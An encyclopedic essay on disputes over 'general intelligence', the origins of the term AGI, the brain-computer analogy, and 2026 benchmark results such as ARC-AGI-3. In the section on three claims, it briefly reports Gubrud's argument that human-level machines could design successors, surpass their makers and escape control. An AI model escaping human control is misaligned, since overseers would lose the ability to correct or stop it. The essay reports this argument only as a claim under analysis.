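# Critiques of "general intelligence" and the brain-machine analogy in AI research

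## What "general intelligence" and "the brain is a computer" mean

General intelligence is a supposed single capacity behind competence at many different mental tasks. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether it exists. The computational metaphor describes the brain as a computer, or the computer as a brain, and neuroscientists disagree about whether this description is metaphorical or literal. Much of the discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) relies on these two ideas. Companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine that matches people across most mental tasks. Forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain.

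Some linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists object that "general intelligence" is a statistic and "the brain is a computer" is a figure of speech, and that people have mistaken both for facts. Their opponents reply that the phrases describe something real, or that nothing important depends on the wording. The two sides disagree partly because each phrase has more than one meaning.

### Correlation and breadth

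The psychological idea of general intelligence began with a 1904 study of schoolchildren by the British psychologist Charles Spearman. *General Intelligence* compared how finely pupils at a village school could discriminate by hearing, sight and touch with how clever three people judged them to be. All nine correlations between the senses and the judgements were positive, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At a preparatory school, boys with good marks in classics, French, English and mathematics also tended to be better at telling musical pitches apart. Spearman corrected the figures for measurement error, concluded that all these performances shared a common element, and provisionally named it "General Intelligence". Later psychologists found that scores within many other batteries of mental tests also all correlate positively with one another, a pattern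 they call the positive manifold.

Spearman was at first wary of treating the common element as a thing. He wrote that a correlation shows that two series share something, but that this might resemble either a stock that two investors both own or the complex set of forces that supposedly linked the weather to sunspots. He considered "thingness" a crutch for popular thought, and even his paper's main conclusion refers to a common "Function (or group of Functions)". According to Science News' *Essence of g*, however, Spearman came to regard the general factor, or g, as a measure of "mental energy". Psychologists still dispute whether g, which is a statistical summary of the correlations, also refers to something that causes them.

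AI researchers mostly use "general" for the range of tasks a system can do. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes this precise by defining a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn at random from a specified environment of tasks. People who disagree about which tasks belong in the environment, or how often each comes up, may reach different verdicts on the same model. The definition does not involve a hidden quality that explains the scores. Dhar and colleagues call belief in such a quality "realism". In their example, engineers can train and grade a robot on handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has an underlying "athletic intelligence".

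In psychology, general intelligence describes correlations between abilities and not simply how many abilities there are, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. These correlations are measured across a group of test-takers, whereas breadth is a property of an individual person or machine, so either can occur without the other. If everyone in a town could solve every problem in a large battery of tests, each resident would be as broad as the tests can measure, but their scores would not correlate because they would all be the same. Conversely, if some pocket calculators were well made and others faulty, the good ones would do better at addition, multiplication and square roots, so the scores would correlate strongly even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

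Because "general intelligence" has more than one meaning, it is easy to slip from one to another in the middle of an argument. Someone might say that a language model (a neural network trained first to predict text) has general intelligence, meaning that it does well on many tests. A listener might take the phrase to mean whatever underlies people's performance on all sorts of tests, including ones they have not yet taken, and conclude that the model will cope with tasks nobody has tried on it. That conclusion may be right, but the expectation about people rests on correlations measured in people, and a similar expectation about models needs measurements of models.

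Some recent work draws on both meanings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived largely from correlations between test scores. The paper takes ten domains from the theory, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score". GPT-4, a 2023 model from the company OpenAI, scored 27%. Its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage. Correlations between people's test scores helped to set the boundaries between the domains, but they aren't used to calculate the total. The total measures breadth relative to an educated adult, and its meaning wouldn't change if g turned out to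 be a statistical by-product.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) borrows more from the same theory, taking it as evidence that human general intelligence consists in being adequate in every domain at once, since a severe deficit in one usually impairs a person's functioning. It then extends this principle to machines. That step needs a separate argument, because the finding that human abilities depend on one another is about people, and a machine built differently might lack one ability and lose little else. Krakauer observes that the AI debate about general intelligence has made little reference to the psychological literature. These two papers do draw on it, so it is all the more necessary to ask which part they use.

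### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud applied the term to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not need to be conscious. Gubrud's test was whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

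In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls looking for a book title in about 2002 with his fellow editor, Cassio Pennachin. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel used it for the book and then used it widely. The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel learned of only some years later. Goertzel lists the name's connection with the g factor in psychology as one of its strong points. So the ambiguity was there early on, and at least one person who popularised the term considered it an advantage.

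The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name also appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the name as a put-down of everybody else's research.

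More definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomy out of theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that their score does not measure economic know-how. A machine could therefore be an AGI under one definition but not the other.

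### Machines as models of the brain

People compared the nervous system to machinery long before computers existed. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces several of these comparisons, drawing on a 1993 survey by Smith. In the seventeenth century, Descartes described the nerves in terms of hydraulic machinery. In the nineteenth, physiologists likened nerves to telegraph wires, and Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano on which different combinations of keys produce different chords. The twentieth-century zoologist John Z. Young drew on the wiring of telecommunications. Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, takes this history to show that the computer comparison is a product of our own period rather than something the facts require. The history is a reason for caution, but it is not enough to determine whether the latest comparison is wrong, which depends on what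 brains do and on what exactly the comparison means.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, gave the comparison a mathematical form. They described an idealised nerve cell that either fires or stays silent, depending on whether enough of the cells connected to it have just fired. A cell with two inputs performs the logical operation "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if it fires when at least one is active. An input that prevents firing supplies "not". Networks of these cells can therefore work out any statement that combines the three operations, as the circuits of a digital computer do. McCulloch and Pitts proved this about their simplified cells, and experiments are needed to show how closely real neurons resemble them.

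Meanwhile, people were also describing machines in human terms. A "computer" was originally a person who performed calculations, and the word later came to mean the machine that took over the work. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) lists publications from the 1940s that introduced the new machines to readers, with titles such as "It Thinks With Electrons" and "Giant Brains or Machines That Think". People had therefore compared brains and machines in both directions before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence.

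The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding proposal by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten researchers to spend two months studying how machines might use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They based the work on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. Bender complains that the word "conjecture" excused them from defending the idea or defining its terms. One can also read the word as an honest label for a working hypothesis, to be judged by the research that follows.

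On either reading, the conjecture is narrower than people often suppose. It refers to features of intelligence, in the plural, and does not claim that one capacity underlies them. It claims that a machine could simulate what intelligence involves, not that the brain works like a digital computer. A program can similarly simulate weather without being a weather system. McCarthy and colleagues did briefly compare brains and computers. They wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

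### Metaphor, analogy and theory

"The brain is a computer" can be meant in three ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. The first is as a metaphor, which borrows words from one subject to describe another. People who say they lack the "bandwidth" for a meeting are speaking metaphorically, so measuring their neurons would not refute them. The second is as an analogy, an explicit comparison that holds in some respects and fails in others. In an example from Baria and Cross, a neuroscientist who likens the retina to a camera's image sensor means that both turn light into electrical signals, not that the eye stores photographs.

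A literal theory makes a claim that is true or false as it stands. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that the brain is "a biological computer" in the way that the heart is a biological pump. Defenders of the literal view argue that brains and laptops both satisfy an abstract, mathematical definition of a computer, not that they resemble each other. Baria and Cross concede that this may be correct, but answer that a true statement can still mislead. Their example is that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but a campaign to publicise this would be unwise. Their reply concerns how to talk to the public, not whether the theory is true.

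The distinction matters more if metaphors affect how people think. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that metaphors organise thought as well as speech. In their best-known example, English speakers describe argument as war when they talk of attacking positions, defending claims, and winning or losing. Lakoff and Johnson held that people also think of argument as war, and therefore treat the other party as an opponent. Some experiments also suggest that metaphors influence thought. Baria and Cross cite one from 2011 in which attitudes to crime shifted according to whether a text called it a "virus" or a "beast".

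By the same reasoning, a person who hears that computers have "memory" and brains "process" information may come to expect further similarities that nobody has demonstrated. This is a good reason to check which assumptions a metaphor has added to an argument, but the conclusion may still be true even if the metaphor is misleading.

### Three claims and a test

Both disputed ideas turn up in everyday claims about AI, and three of these can stand for many others.

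One claim is that a particular AI model has general intelligence. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics, made a claim of this kind about current AI systems in *Nature*. According to the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and set aside the view that it does not exist even in humans.

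Another claim is that machines will match the brain by a given year. Gubrud made an early version of it in a 1997 paper, arguing from a simple extrapolation of computing power that computers would equal human brains at the same cost within a few decades.

The last argument is "AI will surpass human intelligence and so become dangerous". Gubrud also reported a form of it, in which machines that reach human-equivalent ability help design their successors, surpass their makers and escape control.

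The critics may be right about general intelligence, or about the brain, without being right about all three claims. Rejecting a concept undermines a claim only if the claim depends on that concept. When astronomers gave up the idea that the sun travels round the earth, they had to abandon the doctrine that the earth is at the centre of the universe, but tables of sunrise times remained useful. To test a claim, one can restate it without the disputed concept and check whether it still supports the conclusion people draw from it. A claim that passes may still be false for some other reason.

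What a claim assumes can depend on what the speaker means. "This model has general intelligence" may mean only that the model does well at a wide range of tasks, which doesn't require a common cause behind the scores. It does require one if the speaker means that the model has a hidden capacity that guarantees success at untried tasks. Forecasters who predict when machines will match the brain need a way to express the brain's work in a computer's units if they compare processing speeds, but not if they use a record of the tasks that machines can do. In the claim about danger, "so" might mean that the danger follows from a machine's position on a single scale of intelligence, or from particular abilities that can be described without such a scale, such as designing better machines or breaking into computer networks.

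## The case that machines are acquiring general intelligence

Some researchers think that machines already have general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that the large language models of early 2026 qualify if we hold them to no higher standard than people. Other researchers replied, also in *Nature*, that good answers are weak evidence of intelligence. Models have since made rapid progress on a test designed to be unfamiliar to them, which both sides need to explain.

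### Breadth, depth and three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. In applying this definition, they look for both breadth and depth, as Erika Johnson explains in a University of California account of their Comment. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in those areas.

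According to Daily Nous, they hold that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but that some cases are clear. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. On this view, a system can have more or less general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, and is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed exchange. Johnson reports that in a March 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.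 The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, since hardly any people reach it.

All of this assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set the contrary view aside because they consider it too far from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, identified this as the important step and doubted that Turing would have taken it. In his paper, Turing asks whether machines can think, and he barely uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

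The conclusion depends on the assumption that individual humans have general intelligence. Chen recognises this in telling Johnson that current models have it "insofar as individual humans possess" it. If people turned out not to have it, one could still say that models can do most of the mental work an individual person can. That comparison is the more useful part of the argument for anyone who wants to know what the models can do.

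*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on the philosopher P. D. Magnus's blog, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. It also warns that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people come to treat intelligence as one sort of thing. Chen and colleagues could accept much of this, because their definition counts abilities and does not claim that anything unifies them.

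### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people to be intelligent by listening to what they say and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. No single observation is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they want to judge machines the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided.

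Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that, if true, would best explain the evidence. For example, someone who wakes to find the street wet concludes that it has rained. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on what else the person knows. Seeing a street-cleaning lorry parked at the corner would weaken it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the corresponding objection in the same Daily Nous discussion. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an item in a grocery store grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, when a person answers a hard question, we know that an unaided human brain produced the answer, and we have some idea from our own case of what that involves. But we know that engineers built the language model,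 which never grew up or went to school. Maudlin thinks that using this information is ordinary good reasoning, not a bias against machines.

Maudlin also recalls an old thought experiment about an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any written test, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin replies that its size doesn't matter, because the example shows that intelligence must be more than giving good answers.

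This is a serious problem for defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, but less of one for using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Because nobody could build the table, a machine that copes with questions nobody anticipated must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. The evidence therefore gets stronger as the questions get less familiar.

It also matters whether Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean breadth or an inner capacity. If they mean breadth, a model's results on some tasks are a sample from which they infer that it would do well on the rest. If they mean an inner capacity, that capacity is only one possible explanation of the results, and Maudlin's objection applies fully. The Comment's definition concerns breadth, but its comparison with how we judge other people suggests an inner capacity, since someone who calls a colleague intelligent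 usually means more than that the colleague has done well so far.

### What they say general intelligence does not require

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, several of which they think set a standard that people would fail. One is that language models "hallucinate", meaning they tend to state falsehoods as facts. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, often assert them with confidence, and are still intelligent. This refutes the idea that a generally intelligent system must be perfect. Commenters at Daily Nous complained more narrowly that models make different kinds of mistakes from people and give less warning of them. A philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside their expertise, so a listener knows when to be careful.

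Another objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. They accuse the objectors of anthropocentric bias. The commenter Daniel Story noticed that this charge is in tension with their definition, which is framed in terms of what humans can do, some of which involves moving about. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that the real worry is whether a system can act, observe the result and adapt. A system does not need arms or legs to do that, and experimenters can test for it with a computer game.

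On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that the models of early 2026 did not form their own goals and typically acted only when a user set them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when consulted and otherwise does nothing. They think the Oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence. Conner objected that general intelligence might well include forming new goals in new situations, and that the example does not show otherwise. The disagreement is largely about what to include in the definition. Two people who agree about what a model does unprompted can disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent without disagreeing about any other fact.

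The objection about learning is harder to settle by definition. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, where the master already has the skill. But general intelligence is valuable partly because it can acquire new skills, and a slow learner is at a disadvantage in doing so.

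Chen and colleagues also argue that a generally intelligent system need not work like a human mind, since the brain may be only one of several possible designs. Their critics made this claim a central point of dispute.

### The replies in Nature

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their *Nature* reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies have strong reasons to score well, and may train a model on a benchmark's questions or close imitations of them. The model may then do much worse on real problems that differ only slightly from those questions.

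Their history is too simple, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about practical usefulness, so practical definitions are not just a recent dilution. But their point about benchmarks does not depend on the history. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, but became unstable when researchers made minor changes. A model that can answer without information it should need has probably found a shortcut.

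They also argue that very different processes can produce similar answers. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted new photographs correctly, but this is little evidence that pigeons can reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often matched. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating. This supports the commenters' complaint about hallucination, because a user who saw only the cases where people and models agreed would not learn how the models behave in doubtful cases.

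Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. Firms can be slow to reorganise around a capable technology, so modest returns are poor evidence about what it can do. These studies also date from 2025 or earlier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the open mathematical problems that models had solved by the time they wrote because the models were searching and recombining known techniques, but human mathematicians do much of that too.

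In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) attacks the comparison with other people. Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box. Vannacci argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we can explain what language models do because engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a machine's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

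This requirement seems too strict, although the asymmetry is real. Any machine that people understood completely would fail it, whatever it could do. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour entirely in terms of neurons, people would fail it too, and few would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a model is different from knowing how it arrives at a particular answer. Saying that a model predicts text may be as incomplete an explanation of a correct proof as saying that a mathematician's neurons fire. Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

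### A test built to be unfamiliar

Both sides agree that performance on new problems matters. Chen and colleagues have to answer the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models remain brittle outside familiar tests. Researchers can check these predictions by giving models problems that are new to them.

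*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They keep 110 of the games private.

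Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they saw it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that each one met this standard, not that a typical person would solve them all.

For each level that an AI system completes, the designers divide the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the system took, and square the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to finish, or that it finished by inefficient trial and error.

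In March 2026 the four leading models that the foundation tested all scored 0.5% or less. Later in the year, Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The large rise came in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's next model in two setups. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the foundation's figures for an updated version in November.

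| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (best of four models) | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted one, software preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% is therefore a result of the model and software together, not the model alone. It adds that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared that figure with the 7.8% from the standard setup. Within the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

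The extra software supplies memory, which human players also have, rather than strategies for particular games. An earlier experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how badly such strategies can transfer. Researchers wrote supporting software using a few public environments, and the foundation then tested it on others. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, by contrast, is an average over a whole set of private environments.

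### What the scores show

The results are strong evidence against the prediction that language models must fail on new problems. Models could not have memorized the answers unless the private games had leaked. Random guessing would not have worked either, because the designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. Critics who cited the March scores as evidence that models lack flexibility should accept the November scores as evidence that models have gained some.

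ARC Prize also examined how Astra played. Astra wrote itself compressed notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. When ARC Prize let it write and run programs, it built small models of the games and checked their predictions against what happened next. This is some evidence about process as well as output, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues had asked for. Marcus, one of those colleagues, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and took its symbolic models as a vindication of his long-held view that AI needed them. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that success on the benchmark did not prove AGI.

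The foundation agrees about AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike Chen and colleagues, it includes efficient learning in the definition, and by the foundation's own measure Astra now learns these games more efficiently than people do. However, that measure counts actions only from the first move of the game and leaves out the enormous amount of data used to train the model beforehand. The objection that children learn from far less data therefore still stands.

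The skill may also not extend far beyond games of this type. A company could train a model on thousands of lookalike games without ever seeing the private ones. The foundation believes something similar happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or named the test. Systems built for the new benchmark can do well on it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard result, though the competition uses a different private set.

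If Astra had become more flexible across the board, one would expect it to have improved on other tests too, but the evidence is mixed. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, and that it got worse at banking support and scientific programming. According to Mowshowitz, the November version roughly doubled the previous best score on a robotics benchmark. He also found that it solved extremely hard problems but often failed to grasp what its user wanted. The games do not test whether a model can grasp what a user wants, since their rules are fixed and each level has a definite end. The model's instructions also state that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, though it has to discover what winning consists of.

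None of this evidence shows whether a single capacity explains the model's success. The designers say the games require exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and they combine all four into one measure of efficiency. A high score shows that a system is good enough at each of these, but it would be just as high if the four abilities had nothing in common.

One model's scores cannot show a common factor, because that takes correlations across many models. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores directly support the claim that it can work out unfamiliar puzzle games, whether or not there is a common factor. The claim that it would therefore be equally good at nursing or diplomacy needs further evidence, either that these abilities go together in models or that this model has succeeded at nursing and diplomacy.

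## The linguists' case against the vocabulary of AI

Some critics think the trouble starts with the term "artificial intelligence" itself. Bender argues that it has never named a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, and generate text and pictures. Bender says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single machine that can learn almost anything.

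Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put the argument to general readers in their book *The AI Con* (2025). "I don't think AI is a thing," Bender told GeekWire. She accepts that automation has its uses but wants people to judge each tool by asking what task it takes over, whose labour went into it, and whether its makers evaluated it on anything resembling that task.

This is sound advice for anyone buying software. A hospital choosing a transcription program learns nothing from how well another program plays chess. Bender adds that the shared name helps salespeople, because a customer impressed by a chatbot may credit unrelated products with similar abilities.

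The experimental evidence that people infer intelligence from a range of functions is weak. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three rated it as more multifunctional, but the extra functions had no other reliable effect. People who thought the assistant more multifunctional also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent tended to trust it more. However, they made all these judgements at the same time, so it is unclear which influenced which. The functions also belonged to one assistant, whereas Bender's complaint is about separate products that share a label.

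### One model, unrelated tasks

Much of Bender's list is indeed made up of separate systems. A program that matches faces cannot predict how proteins fold. But the large language models of 2026 do many jobs that each used to need a separate program.

In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a low-resolution scan of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's marshals in 1809. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 different kinds. Common letters of the alphabet have several interchangeable signs, which makes it harder to break the code by counting how often each sign appears. Astra transcribed the scan, searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had catalogued without connecting it to this letter. The key covered 33 signs, which make up about a third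 of the text. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports that Astra solved the rest with a program it wrote. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP story from October, the keeper of an online list of unsolved ciphers said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

GPT-6 Astra also learned to play unfamiliar puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, can steer a simulated humanoid robot as well, and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in a November 2026 test by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

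A defender of Bender's view might answer that these are all one task, because a deciphered letter, a move in a game and a command to a robot can all take the form of text. But if producing text covers all of that, we can't infer what a model is unable to do from the fact that it was built only to produce text. A defender might also point out that Astra relied on a web search and a conventional program, but Astra chose the search and wrote the program itself.

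Bender distinguishes three things that researchers mean by "generalization". The first is that a system works on data not used to develop it. The second is that one type of algorithm suits many tasks, although each system trained with it remains a specialist. The third is an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, an ambition that Bender considers far more problematic. Astra does not exactly match any of the three. It is a single trained system that does unrelated tasks, which is more than a reusable algorithm, but it might still learn less flexibly than a person. The claim that AI products are all separate, purpose-built systems is therefore out of date for these models, though still true of many other products called AI.

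### Reading a mind into text

Bender's other main argument concerns the people who read what chatbots write. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mainly turns patients' statements into questions, so it needed hardly any knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and psychologists talked of using it to give more people therapy.

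The tendency to attribute understanding to such programs became known as the Eliza effect. Bender explains it by how people understand each other. Listeners go beyond the words to work out what this speaker, with this knowledge and in this situation, must have been trying to convey. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a visitor to shut the window. Readers likewise have to imagine a mind behind a text to make sense of it, and they do so by reflex even when a machine produced it.

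The Eliza effect is a good reason to distrust impressions gained from conversation. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the philosopher Peter Millican made this point about the Turing test at a 2025 meeting, saying ELIZA showed that deceiving people is much easier than anyone had thought. GPT-4.5's success in passing for human is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

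Other evidence does not depend on a reader's impression. Software calculates the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Church published the key to the letter, so anyone can apply it to the signs and check whether it produces coherent French. A historian told Live Science that Napoleon's instructions for the letter's contents also survive, and that the deciphered text matches them.

Bender also argues that language models do not understand the text they produce. Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, describes language as a system that pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. On this argument, language models train only on the forms, so they have no way to learn the meanings. That premise is less clearly true of newer models such as Astra, which could read images as well as text. The argument is also difficult to use for predicting what models will fail to do. A model may do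 well at a task that does not require understanding, and if it succeeds at one that does, that is evidence that the argument is wrong.

### Names that assume the answer

Programmers give the parts of a program mnemonic names to remind themselves what each part is for. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned fellow AI researchers that these names could mislead them. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that the program understands, which still needs to be proved. McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 performs some part of understanding.

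One can do the same with today's models. If we call GPT-6.2 Astra "G0034", it is still true that G0034 worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but "G0034 is intelligent" sounds like a claim that needs an argument.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same habit in the names of benchmarks. One set of language tasks is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When machines outscored the people who had taken benchmarks like this, headlines said that AI had outperformed humans at understanding language. Mitchell objects that such benchmarks test only limited versions of the abilities in their names, and that machines can succeed on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Psychologists would say that the benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't adequately measure what they are said to measure.

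Bender traces one such claim from its source to the press. The paper introducing SuperGLUE, a harder version of the benchmark, presented it as a rigorous test of language understanding. In 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. A news report then turned this claim about a particular set of questions into a claim about an ability, saying that the model had outperformed humans in natural language understanding.

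Wishful naming is one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident predictions about AI. Another is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. People make this mistake because they are unaware of how much work goes into seeing and moving. Computers mastered chess long before they could cross a crowded room. Mitchell also criticises the assumption that intelligence resides entirely in the brain.

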